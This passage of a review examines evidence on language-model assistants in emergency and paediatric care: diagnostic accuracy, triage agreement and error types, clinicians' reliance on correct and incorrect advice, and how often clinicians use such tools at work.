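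ChatGPT-4o scored 72.5 out of 80 and was completely wrong in only four cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.75, close to the average scores of the paediatric residents (64.0) and the paediatric emergency physicians (60.9). Emergency medicine residents averaged 44.3. This result may be the most relevant to general emergency departments, where most American children receive emergency care.

The conditions favoured the models. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they would at work. Del Monte and colleagues left out trauma and any case in which the diagnosis had depended mainly on tests. The two investigators who wrote the vignettes also scored the answers. A doctor had already examined each child and recorded the findings. One vignette describes a three-year-old girl with a rash that does not fade under pressure and tiny bleeding spots on her palate, which the model could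 know about only because someone had looked in her mouth.

Both leading models date from 2024. Newer ones would probably score higher, though ChatGPT-4o left only 7.5 points to gain.

*Large Language Models as Decision Support Tools in Pediatric Emergency Medicine* (Feiner, Castle and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 test of seven assistants on 25 complex or rare paediatric emergency cases. Claude diagnosed 24 correctly, Microsoft Copilot 23, Perplexity 22 and Gemini 20. The other three, by elimination ChatGPT, DeepSeek and OpenEvidence, diagnosed 18 or 19. OpenEvidence, a literature assistant made for clinicians, therefore did worse on these cases than several general chatbots. However, Feiner and colleagues considered OpenEvidence and DeepSeek the best at targeted clinical questions, which are closer to what clinicians ask a guideline assistant.

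The sample is too small to rank the products. A score of 24 out of 25 is consistent with a true accuracy from about 80% to nearly 100%. The conference abstract names the products but not their versions, and the makers have since released newer models.

These results also don't show whether the assistants can give the correct drug dose for a child, such as the adrenaline dose for a child weighing 12 kg. The Turin researchers asked only for diagnoses. Feiner and colleagues judged 88% to 96% of initial treatment plans favourably, depending on the assistant, but a plan can include the right drug with a misplaced decimal point in the dose.

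The youngest children are the least studied. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise in Pediatric Care but Need More Safety, Efficacy Research* (2026) summarises a scoping review (a survey of existing research on a subject) from *JAMA Network Open*. The reviewers found 40 studies published up to July 2025 that had given language models clinical text about children. Of these, 24 covered diagnosis and seven covered treatment planning. Most used a GPT model, and all used models that were at least a year and a half old by the end of 2026. Researchers did not break down the children's ages in 24 studies, and only nine studies included children from birth to five. A good score "in children" may therefore come mostly from schoolchildren, and it may not show how well an assistant would handle a 24-day-old.

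### Diagnosis from emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used real records, which are messier than vignettes, from 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, and two senior physicians each proposed diagnoses from what the record contained at triage, at the emergency doctor's assessment and at admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written them, and could rarely tell.

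At triage, o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% and 50% for the two physicians. After the emergency doctor's assessment, the figures were 72%, 62% and 53%. At admission, they were 82%, 79% and 70%. As more information was added to the record, o1's lead over the better physician fell from nine patients at triage to two at admission.

That is a strong result for a model now two years old, but the comparison was narrow. The physicians worked from text and could not see how ill a patient looked. The scorers gave the same rating only 54% of the time. The comparison ran up to admission, so it left out people who went home. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and whether to admit, and much less about the exact diagnosis.

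Another of their experiments tested the earlier o1-preview on teaching cases. The model earned a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. But it did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. An emergency department should give more weight to the second finding, because a clear and persuasive explanation can still omit a dangerous diagnosis such as meningitis.

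### Over-triage and under-triage

Triage is the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, usually into five levels with level 1 the most urgent. Over-triage puts a patient in too urgent a level, which takes staff and beds from others. Under-triage puts a patient in too low a level, so that a child with sepsis may sit in the waiting room. An accuracy figure combines both errors. So does quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement in these studies:

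κ = 1 − (sum of d² × observed share) ÷ (sum of d² × share expected by chance)

Here d is the number of levels between two ratings, and the sums run over all pairs of levels. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because d is squared, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one, and rating a patient one level too low counts the same as rating the patient one level too high.

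Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, ran seven models from 2025 on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital and compared the models' triage levels with those the doctors had assigned. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed most with the doctors, with a kappa of 0.467 and the same level in 59% of cases. That result excludes the nearly 10% of patients for whom DeepSeek gave an unusable answer. GPT-5 in its faster "Instant" mode agreed least, with a kappa of 0.176.

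On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the doctors had, but some still missed patients who needed a bed. Although GPT-5 Instant tends to over-triage, its main danger is missing patients who need admission. It recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted. Qwen 3 recommended it for 79% of those patients, but also for 43% of those the doctors had not admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 was more balanced, at 75% and 24%.

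Nedos and colleagues also report better performance in children, but their score measures how well the models chose which clinic should see the patient. The models were given each patient's age, so sending a four-year-old to paediatrics was easy and does not show whether they could judge how sick the child was. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.85 out of 1 for referrals to paediatrics but only 0.19 for referrals to the shock room, which depend on severity.

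The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested models on the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, and models reached the top of that range only when the prompt led them through triage step by step. Most models were overconfident, with an average gap of 10 to 36 percentage points between their stated confidence and how often they were right. When the researchers repeated the same cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them, so a nurse who asked twice might get two different triage levels. These models were current in the first half of 2026 at the latest.

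Retrieval also improved triage, mostly by reducing over-triage. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, Wong and Wong (2026) built a system on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, that retrieved sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 past visits to the same hospital. On 236 other visits, retrieval raised accuracy against a consensus of senior nurses from 54% to 80%. Over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30, and under-triage went from four to three, too few to show any difference.

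Wong and Wong also checked the ratings against what later happened to the patients. Of 130 who turned out to be seriously ill, the system had flagged 124 and the original triage nurses 117. Another hospital might not get the same result, because the system drew on cases that reflected local patients and habits.

Two studies tested language models on triage of children. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, on records from a children's emergency department in Seoul, penalising under-triage more heavily than over-triage. They compared the trained model with XGBoost, a conventional statistical method that used only structured data such as vital signs and the main complaint. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3 and nurses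 in Istanbul with paediatric specialists who assessed the same children.

| Setting | Rater | Patients | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | DeepSeek-V3 alone | 236 | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| Hong Kong | DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval | 236 | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Seoul, children | Trained Qwen3-8B | 14,832 | 26.6% | 14.8% |
| Seoul, children | XGBoost | 14,832 | 14.5% | 16.1% |
| Istanbul, children | ChatGPT-4o | 1,505 | 6.0% | 17.9% |
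| Istanbul, children | Grok 3 | 1,505 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Istanbul, children | Nurses | 1,505 | 19.6% | 27.3% |

The Hong Kong rates look low partly because Wong and Wong merged the five levels into three bands and did not count errors within a band. The Istanbul rates come from the study's full cross-tabulation of ratings, which does not match its reported totals for over-triage and under-triage.

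Qwen3-8B was less accurate than XGBoost in Seoul (59% against 69%), so a language model is not necessarily the best software for triage. However, it made fewer of the worst errors. Of 1,669 children in the two most urgent levels, it placed 97 in the two least urgent, while XGBoost placed 143 there. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, Qwen3-8B wrongly downgraded 414 fewer children than XGBoost but wrongly upgraded 1,182 more, or about three extra false alarms for each avoided miss. Many departments might accept that trade-off when they are quiet but not when the waiting room is full.

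Training was essential because, before it, Qwen3-8B was right about 35% of the time, less often than a rule that called every child level 3, which would have been right 45% of the time.

Qwen3-8B also rated four level 1 (most urgent) patients as level 4. Three were toddlers with vomiting, poor intake or a cut foot, whose recorded temperature, oxygen level and blood pressure were stable. Their records contained little to explain why the nurse had chosen level 1, and a model that reads only the record cannot make up for that missing information.

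In Istanbul, Grok 3 recognised 126 of the 129 children whom the specialists considered critical, but it rated half of all the children as more urgent than the specialists did. ChatGPT-4o recognised 107 and made three under-triage errors for every over-triage error. The nurses recognised only 48. The comparison may be unfair to the nurses, since the specialists had more time and could examine the children briefly, and 69 of the 129 critical children went home. The test was also easier than a normal shift in that it excluded children who had arrived by ambulance or with injuries and included none at level 1. Both models were well behind the leading ones by December 2026.

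### Extra tests and the wording of the record

Recommending tests out of caution also adds expense. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) summarises a comparison across 200 cases, in which the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those the physicians chose. Some of the extra tests might find a disease the physicians had missed, so the ratio alone does not show that they were useless. In a febrile baby, though, an unnecessary test may be a lumbar puncture, which can cause the child pain as well as add expense.

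Wording can also push a model towards less urgent advice. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test in which Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, 960 structured queries. ChatGPT Health recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis but under-triaged 52% of emergencies overall. When relatives or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases changed, mostly towards less urgent care. This is a particular risk with small children, because much of their history comes from a parent. A note such as "mum thinks she's just tired" could lower the urgency a model assigns to an infant with sepsis.

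Models may also treat some groups of patients differently, but many hospital records make this hard to check. The Greek hospital did not record ethnicity, so Nedos and colleagues could not test for such differences.

### Newer models and rare errors

Cai and colleagues used the newest models of any test described here, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4. In August 2026 they gave each of six assistants 50 vignettes three times. The vignettes described urological problems as patients might. The assistants gave the right triage advice in 89% of the 900 answers. They recognised between 93% and 100% of the emergencies, depending on the model.

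These figures are better than most of those from the hospital records, but the task was easier because it had only three levels of urgency, covered one specialty and gave fairly complete descriptions. Reviewers judged 28 answers (3.1%) dangerous, meaning that they could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment. The share of vignettes for which all three answers gave the same triage advice ranged from 78% to 96% across models. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended less than immediate emergency care at least once for three of the 25 emergencies. Models released since August may do better, but their makers' general benchmark scores can't be used to establish whether they give better advice about sick infants.

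Small tests are also poor at ruling out rare errors. If an assistant makes no mistakes in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After a perfect score on 25 cases, the true error rate could therefore still be about 12%. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers need about 300 cases with no errors.

Those 300 cases also have to be of the right kind. The Seoul test included 2,019 infants under one year old, far more than most tests, but few of them would have had a serious bacterial infection. Rare cases are easier to collect for tests without a clinician, because researchers can pool stored records from many hospitals and select those cases deliberately.

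Even a large test of this kind gives the assistant information that is already organised. The Istanbul researchers typed every child's age, complaint, chronic diseases and vital signs into the same template, and the Turin vignettes followed a fixed layout. Brodeur and colleagues warn that models may perform better on cases tidied up by clinicians than on ordinary clinical data. A hurried question like "Fever, 3 weeks old, LP?" lacks this structure and detail, but an assistant that scored 96% on complete cases may answer it just as confidently.

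## Experiments in which clinicians use an assistant on written cases

A doctor with an accurate assistant may still ignore its correct answers or follow its wrong ones. To find out how often this happens, researchers give doctors written cases and let them consult a model. The first large trials tested whether access to a model helped, and later experiments examined what doctors did when the model was wrong.

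### Access to GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. Both groups could also use Google, the reference work UpToDate and anything else they normally consulted. They had an hour for up to six vignettes and earned points for their diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each one, and the next steps they proposed. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so access to the model had no clear effect on scores.

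GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt for that test, whereas 29 of the 50 physicians used language models less than once a month, if at all. Even so, the physicians gained little from access to a model that scored higher than they did.

Results were better for treatment decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 physicians how they would manage five cases, each revealed in stages. The average score was 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% with the usual resources alone, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. Physicians lost no points for wrong answers, which favoured those who wrote more, and the difference fell to 3.7 points after adjustment for answer length. Raters judged that about 8% of responses in each group could cause severe harm.

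The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, averaging over 13 minutes. A doctor planning a hospital admission may be able to spare two minutes, but one treating anaphylaxis probably can't, because they may need to repeat the adrenaline after five minutes.

In both trials, the physicians saw whatever GPT-4 wrote. An average score therefore combines the cases in which it helped with any in which it misled them, which hides the harm from its errors.

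### Planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations. They recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes with the usual reference sources, and could also choose to read the recommendations.

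Twenty-two physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes a points system much like the one in the first GPT-4 trial. A participant names three possible diagnoses, lists findings for and against each, picks the most likely one and proposes up to three next steps.

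| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, including the three in which both groups saw the same advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score on those three fell by about 28 points. It probably fell further among the physicians who read the recommendations, since nearly a third of participants never consulted ChatGPT.

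These physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done worse, or they might have consulted ChatGPT less often and so seen fewer of the errors.

### Is it automation bias?

Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had caused automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial does not isolate automation bias, because wrong information from any source misleads doctors. A textbook misprint or a confident but mistaken senior colleague can also lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

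Both groups got their advice from ChatGPT, so the gap between them shows how much the errors mattered, but not whether it mattered that a machine had made them. A bigger gap is therefore not necessarily a sign of stronger automation bias, although the registration counts it as one.

To settle this, researchers could give a third group of physicians the same errors in the same words, but attribute them to a colleague or a textbook. If these physicians lost just as many points, they would have been misled by plausible wrong information in general. If they lost fewer, the difference would measure the extra trust physicians place in the machine.

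A hospital deciding whether to buy an assistant needs to know how much harm its errors do. Researchers could measure this by adding a fourth group that received no advice. The control group's score of 84.9% can't serve as the baseline because some of those physicians had ChatGPT's help. Suppose that in the three altered vignettes the control group scored 85%, the other group scored 57%, and physicians without advice would have scored 75%. Then 18 points of the 28-point gap would be harm done by the errors, and the remaining ten would be help that the other group missed.

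An experiment with people who were not acting as clinicians gives the objection some support. Mattea Sim and colleagues showed people summaries of an event they had already seen. Khusainov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* that 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary later got a key detail right, against 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The effect persisted whether people believed a human or an AI had written the summary. Remembering an event is different from diagnosing a patient, though, and doctors may have firmer opinions about computers than the public has about the author of a summary.

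How to prevent similar errors depends on why the doctor accepted this one. If doctors trust machines too much, a course on the weaknesses of language models is a sensible remedy. But if they believe any well-written clinical text, such a course would not address the problem, and the department needs a quick way to check claims from any source.

The trial also doesn't show what each physician would have answered alone, so readers can't tell from the published scores which physicians gave up a correct diagnosis and which would have been wrong anyway.

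### CORA: an answer before and after the advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded clinicians' unaided answers first. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented assistant for dermatology. For this experiment, it searched 72 European guidelines and a standard textbook, checked whether it had found enough information, and searched up to two more times if it had not. An open-weight model, Llama-4 Scout, then chose an answer and listed the passages it had used.

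Forty-six physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries took part, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions taken from existing test collections. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own. This produced 736 pairs of first and final answers.

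| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Accuracy rose 11.8 percentage points, from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

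Some of this gain may not come from CORA. Everyone answered alone first and then with help, and people sometimes correct themselves when they look at a question again. The physicians also had no reference books the first time. The control group in the first GPT-4 trial had UpToDate and Google, which may partly explain why GPT-4 added only two points there while CORA appeared to add nearly 12. A comparison group with the same guidelines and an ordinary search box would show how much CORA contributed.

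### Two measures of reliance

The net gain does not show how physicians treated wrong advice, because in most cases the advice was right. The published counts allow the 736 decisions to be divided according to who was right at the start:

| CORA's answer | Physician's first answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
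| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The second row gives the cases for adoption of correct advice, and the third gives those for resistance to wrong advice.

Adoption of correct advice = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

Resistance to wrong advice = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

When CORA contradicted a right answer, the physicians gave up that answer 17 times out of 48 (about 35%). The same 17 reversals are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. The low percentages in the older studies that Goddard collected are also shares of all cases.

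In the other six of the 23 overturned answers, CORA's advice had supported the physician's correct answer, but the physician changed it anyway. Second thoughts or misclicks could explain these changes, since people also change answers for reasons unrelated to the advice.

Chanda and colleagues regard the two rates as evidence of discriminating reliance. They take automation bias to mean high adoption with resistance close to zero, which is a very strict definition. A physician who abandons a correct answer one time in three after wrong advice is checking some of the advice but missing many of its errors, and that fits the usual definition of automation bias reasonably well.

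The physicians made more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who always copied it would on average have scored higher than the physicians did using their own judgement. The same imbalance appeared in the first GPT-4 trial, where the model alone outscored the doctors who had access to it.

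That does not make copying a good policy. The questions suited CORA, because Chanda and colleagues kept only those for which it rated its search results as sufficient, fewer than half of the original collection. A guideline assistant in a hospital would have to answer the other questions too, or indicate that it cannot. The scoring also gave every answer equal weight, however serious a mistake would have been for a patient.

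In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell from 52% (48 right) without it to 34% (31 right) with it. The physicians already found these questions harder than the rest, on which their unaided accuracy was 73%. CORA therefore tended to make errors on the questions where physicians were least able to catch them.

Physicians' accuracy rose by 16 points on the questions CORA got right and fell by 18 points on those it got wrong. If physicians always reacted this way, CORA could be wrong roughly half the time, or slightly less, before it lowered their average score. A department that tracked only overall accuracy might therefore see an improvement even with a rather poor assistant, and miss the errors the assistant caused.

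### When the citation looks right

Chanda and colleagues also divided the disagreements by whether the physician had judged at least one cited passage to support CORA's answer.

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of correct advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

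The physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a passage seemed to support a wrong one. When no passage did, they almost always kept their answer. In total, they gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 17 cases.

It was reasonable for the physicians to give weight to the citations. Three physicians judged the cited passages for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority view. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where the majority found at least one passage supportive and on 65.8% of the others. It still got 24 questions wrong, and the majority saw support for 11 of those answers. Checking the citations could have exposed the other 13 errors, but it made these 11 more convincing.

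Chanda and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in passages that are on the right subject but do not establish the answer. In the case of the 24-day-old girl with a fever, an assistant might say that a lumbar puncture is unnecessary and cite the American guideline's advice for infants aged 29 to 60 days whose blood markers are normal. That advice does concern well-appearing babies with a fever, but she is too young for it to apply. A doctor who opened the link to check that the guideline contained the advice would find it there and could still miss the age difference.

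The two resistance figures are based on 23 and 25 decisions, so a single decision changes either figure by about four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for answers that seemed supported and 79% to 100% for the others. These intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 57 points.

It is even less certain that the passages caused physicians to switch answers. Chanda and colleagues relied on each physician's own opinion of whether a passage was supportive, given after seeing CORA's answer, rather than randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive passages. A physician who was unsure of the first answer may have been readier than a confident one both to see support in the same passage and to switch. That doubt could produce the whole pattern even if the passages had no influence.

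The answer in a test collection can also be out of date or differ from European practice. The scoring might then count an answer as wrong even though the passage supports it.

Other evidence suggests that citations themselves have some influence. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts said they trusted a model's answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Reported trust may not match what doctors do with a diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only match the topic, and would also include answers without citations.

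The experiment by Chanda and colleagues also made physicians look harder at the sources than they would on a shift. They had to rate every passage before moving on, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences. In a busy department, a doctor may never open the link. The citation alone might then reassure the doctor, who would lose the protection that reading an unsupportive passage gave in the experiment. On the other hand, the experiment hid the names of the guidelines, and a real assistant that shows "adult sepsis" in a document's title gives a paediatrician an easy clue that the guidance was not written for children.

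CORA also returned only the chosen option and its passages, with no written argument. Guideline assistants usually write a paragraph or more, and fluent prose can persuade a reader too.

### False abstracts

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a German study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that looked at persuasive text by itself. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four hospitals each read four medical research abstracts written by GPT-5 and said whether they would act on each one. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made claims that the researchers knew to be false, with plausible explanations.

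The physicians would have acted on 31 of the 40 true abstracts they read (78%) and 23 of the 40 false ones (58%). The study's specificity, the share of false abstracts they declined to act on, was therefore 17 of 40 (43%). Yesil writes that they fell for the false abstracts almost as often as they accepted the true ones. That is a little harsh, since the gap was 20 points, but with so few ratings the gap could be due to chance.

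Fewer than half of the abstracts a doctor normally reads are false, so these rates should also be applied to a more realistic mix. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 abstracts are false. At the same rates, physicians would act on about 736 of the 950 true abstracts and 29 of the 50 false ones. Of the abstracts they acted on, 3.8% would be false, compared with 5% of those they read. Reading critically would therefore remove little of the danger, and the physicians would pass over about 214 true findings.

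The physicians rated the true and false abstracts almost the same for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They gave higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they chose to act on, whether or not the claims were true. One would expect this if they had little to judge by except how convincing the text seemed. An abstract reports a result without the underlying data, and it can be well organised even if the result is false.

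Doctors cannot rely on recognising machine-written text to know when to be wary. In *Confidence without consensus?* (2026), reviewers tried to distinguish urology abstracts written by people from those written by three language models. They correctly identified 49% of the AI-written abstracts. The experiment tested whether reviewers could tell who had written the abstracts, and an AI-written abstract may be accurate.

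The German study did not compare GPT-5's false abstracts with equally false ones by human authors, so the objection from Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu applies here too. The physicians may have been responding to good scientific writing, whoever or whatever produced it. The result is still relevant to guideline assistants because the participants included emergency physicians and because an assistant's answer often resembles an abstract, with a few confidently worded sentences and a reason. It suggests that doctors will not reliably notice a false answer by reading it closely without checking another source.

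### What written cases leave out

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) argues that vignettes are secondhand accounts by other clinicians, and that written contests between doctors and models give the models an advantage. This objection is weaker when the experiments described here compare doctors who used an assistant with doctors who did not, because both read the same text. It still applies to the finding that the model alone did better than the doctors.

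Omission errors are hard to measure with written cases, because the cases usually include findings that a doctor would otherwise have to look for. In a real department, if the doctor seeing a child with hives doesn't listen to the chest, nobody discovers the wheeze. A vignette would normally mention the wheeze. The doctor might overlook that sentence, but the experiment can't test whether they would have listened to the chest. These experiments therefore mostly measure commission errors, and a low error rate in them is weak evidence about whether an assistant might lead doctors to skip examinations.

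The participants also had time and quiet. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. CORA's users spent less than two minutes per question, by the researchers' estimate, but they had no interruptions and no deteriorating patients. Attention theory predicts that people with competing tasks will check less, although there is little direct evidence for an effect of haste. All the participants were physicians, so the experiments did not include the nurses who triage patients and draw up children's drugs.

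None of these experiments concentrated on children. The general physicians in the GPT-4 trials worked on cases typical of general adult medicine, and CORA's users answered questions in their own specialty. A general emergency physician who asks about a newborn knows less about the subject than a dermatologist who asks about a rash. Resisting wrong advice depends on already having the right answer, and a doctor who seldom treats newborns will have it less often, but would also have more to gain from correct advice. An experiment with paediatric vignettes could measure both effects.

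Error rates in these studies were unrealistically high. Half of the vignettes in the Pakistani trial's second group had planted errors, and half of the German abstracts were false. CORA's errors were not planted, but their rate of one in eight is still high for a tool in daily use. Physicians who notice one bad answer may become suspicious of the next, which would make them look more careful than they are at work, where months of good answers would give them less reason for suspicion.

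Researchers plant errors because natural ones are so rare that studying them would take many more physicians. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the physician was right in about half of those, which gave the experiment 48 chances to observe resistance to wrong advice. If an assistant were wrong 4% of the time and physicians were again right in half of those cases, getting 50 such chances would take about 2,500 decisions, or more than 150 physicians answering 16 questions each. Splitting the results by citation quality would again leave about 25 decisions in each group.

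The order of events was also artificial. CORA's users had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Other trials have compared this order with showing the advice first. In practice, a doctor who types "Fever, 3 weeks old, LP?" has often not decided anything yet, so they may have no first answer to defend, and the assistant's reply becomes their starting point.

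## Records and surveys of how clinicians use assistants at work

Clinicians at work choose whether to open an assistant, whereas in most experiments with written cases, researchers show participants the assistant's advice. Hospital logs record how often clinicians open the assistant, and surveys give some idea of which tools they use through their personal accounts.

### Use over a shift

SHAKED is a decision support system built on several language models. Researchers evaluated it for four weeks in a busy tertiary emergency department and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Doctors in one unit could use SHAKED, while those in a parallel unit worked as usual. The study covered 1,138 patients in total. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that use of the tool fell steadily from 68% to 30%.

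Bad answers are unlikely to be the reason, because expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and the researchers found no adverse events. Doctors also used SHAKED selectively, with odds of use about three times as high for radiology consultations (odds ratio 2.98, 95% confidence interval 1.58 to 5.63).

Use also fell during each shift. Every further hour multiplied the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a doctor starts a shift with a 60% chance of opening the tool for a given patient:

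odds at the start = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

odds after four hours = 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40

probability after four hours = 0.40 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 29%

On the same assumption, the chance would be 52% after one hour and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the overall decline to fatigue during shifts, but fatigue can't fully explain a fall from 68% to 30% over four weeks, because doctors were presumably no further into their shifts in the last week than in the first. The novelty may have worn off. Hours on shift also reflect more than tiredness, since a doctor near the end of a shift may be finishing with existing patients and have fewer new questions.

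Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with SHAKED, but this could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Neither result shows whether the tool would save time if doctors kept using it. If it saved 20 minutes per patient and doctors used it for half of their patients, the unit's average would fall by only 10 minutes, which is hard to detect when stays last several hours.

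The safety results are also uncertain because the samples were small. One of 100 outputs was inappropriate, so the true rate could be as high as about 5%. If half of the patients were in the unit with SHAKED and doctors used it for half of those, about 285 patients would have been exposed to its advice. Finding no adverse events among that many patients is compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

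Attention theory predicts that busy clinicians will check a machine's advice less. The SHAKED doctors could also leave the tool closed. The pathology staff in Rosbach and colleagues' time-pressure experiment always had the model's estimate on the screen, and they relied on it slightly more under a countdown. Haste may make clinicians less likely to open a tool but more likely to believe it once it is open, which would fit both studies. SHAKED's usage figures can't settle this because they show how often doctors opened the tool, not how carefully they checked its advice. A doctor who opens it once in the ninth hour may be working hard on a difficult case or may be too tired to think it through.

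This affects how a department should display advice. A tool that doctors have to open will do little for them late in a shift, when they may need help most. Showing the advice automatically means they will always see it, including when they are least able to question it.

Clinicians' use of an assistant does not always decline steeply. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60% of new users of Scout, an assistant at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, used it again in the month after their first, and 46% were using it in the sixth month. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that use of a decision support tool in Kenyan primary care clinics rose over three months.

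### What clinicians ask

Clinicians mostly ask about the patient's record when an assistant can read it. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, studied the assistant built into the patient record at a Brussels university hospital. Between May and October 2025, its 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations. Users wanted a specific piece of information in 36.8% of conversations, a summary in 26.5%, help with writing a note in 20.7% and clinical decision support in 11.0%. These shares are approximate because a language model categorised the conversations.

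In the pilot, emergency physicians used the assistant mainly to summarise a patient's history before a consultation. Emergency physicians at that hospital spend an average of 20 minutes per patient preparing for a consultation. Some pilot users also asked for diagnoses. One asked why a patient's oxygen level was falling, and the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered.

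Most people used the assistant lightly. Users averaged between 14 and 15 conversations each in just over five months, although 561 users (54.6%) used it at least weekly. Nearly 89% of conversations took place on weekdays, which make up 71% of the week. Emergency departments are open every day, so much of this use probably came from wards and clinics.

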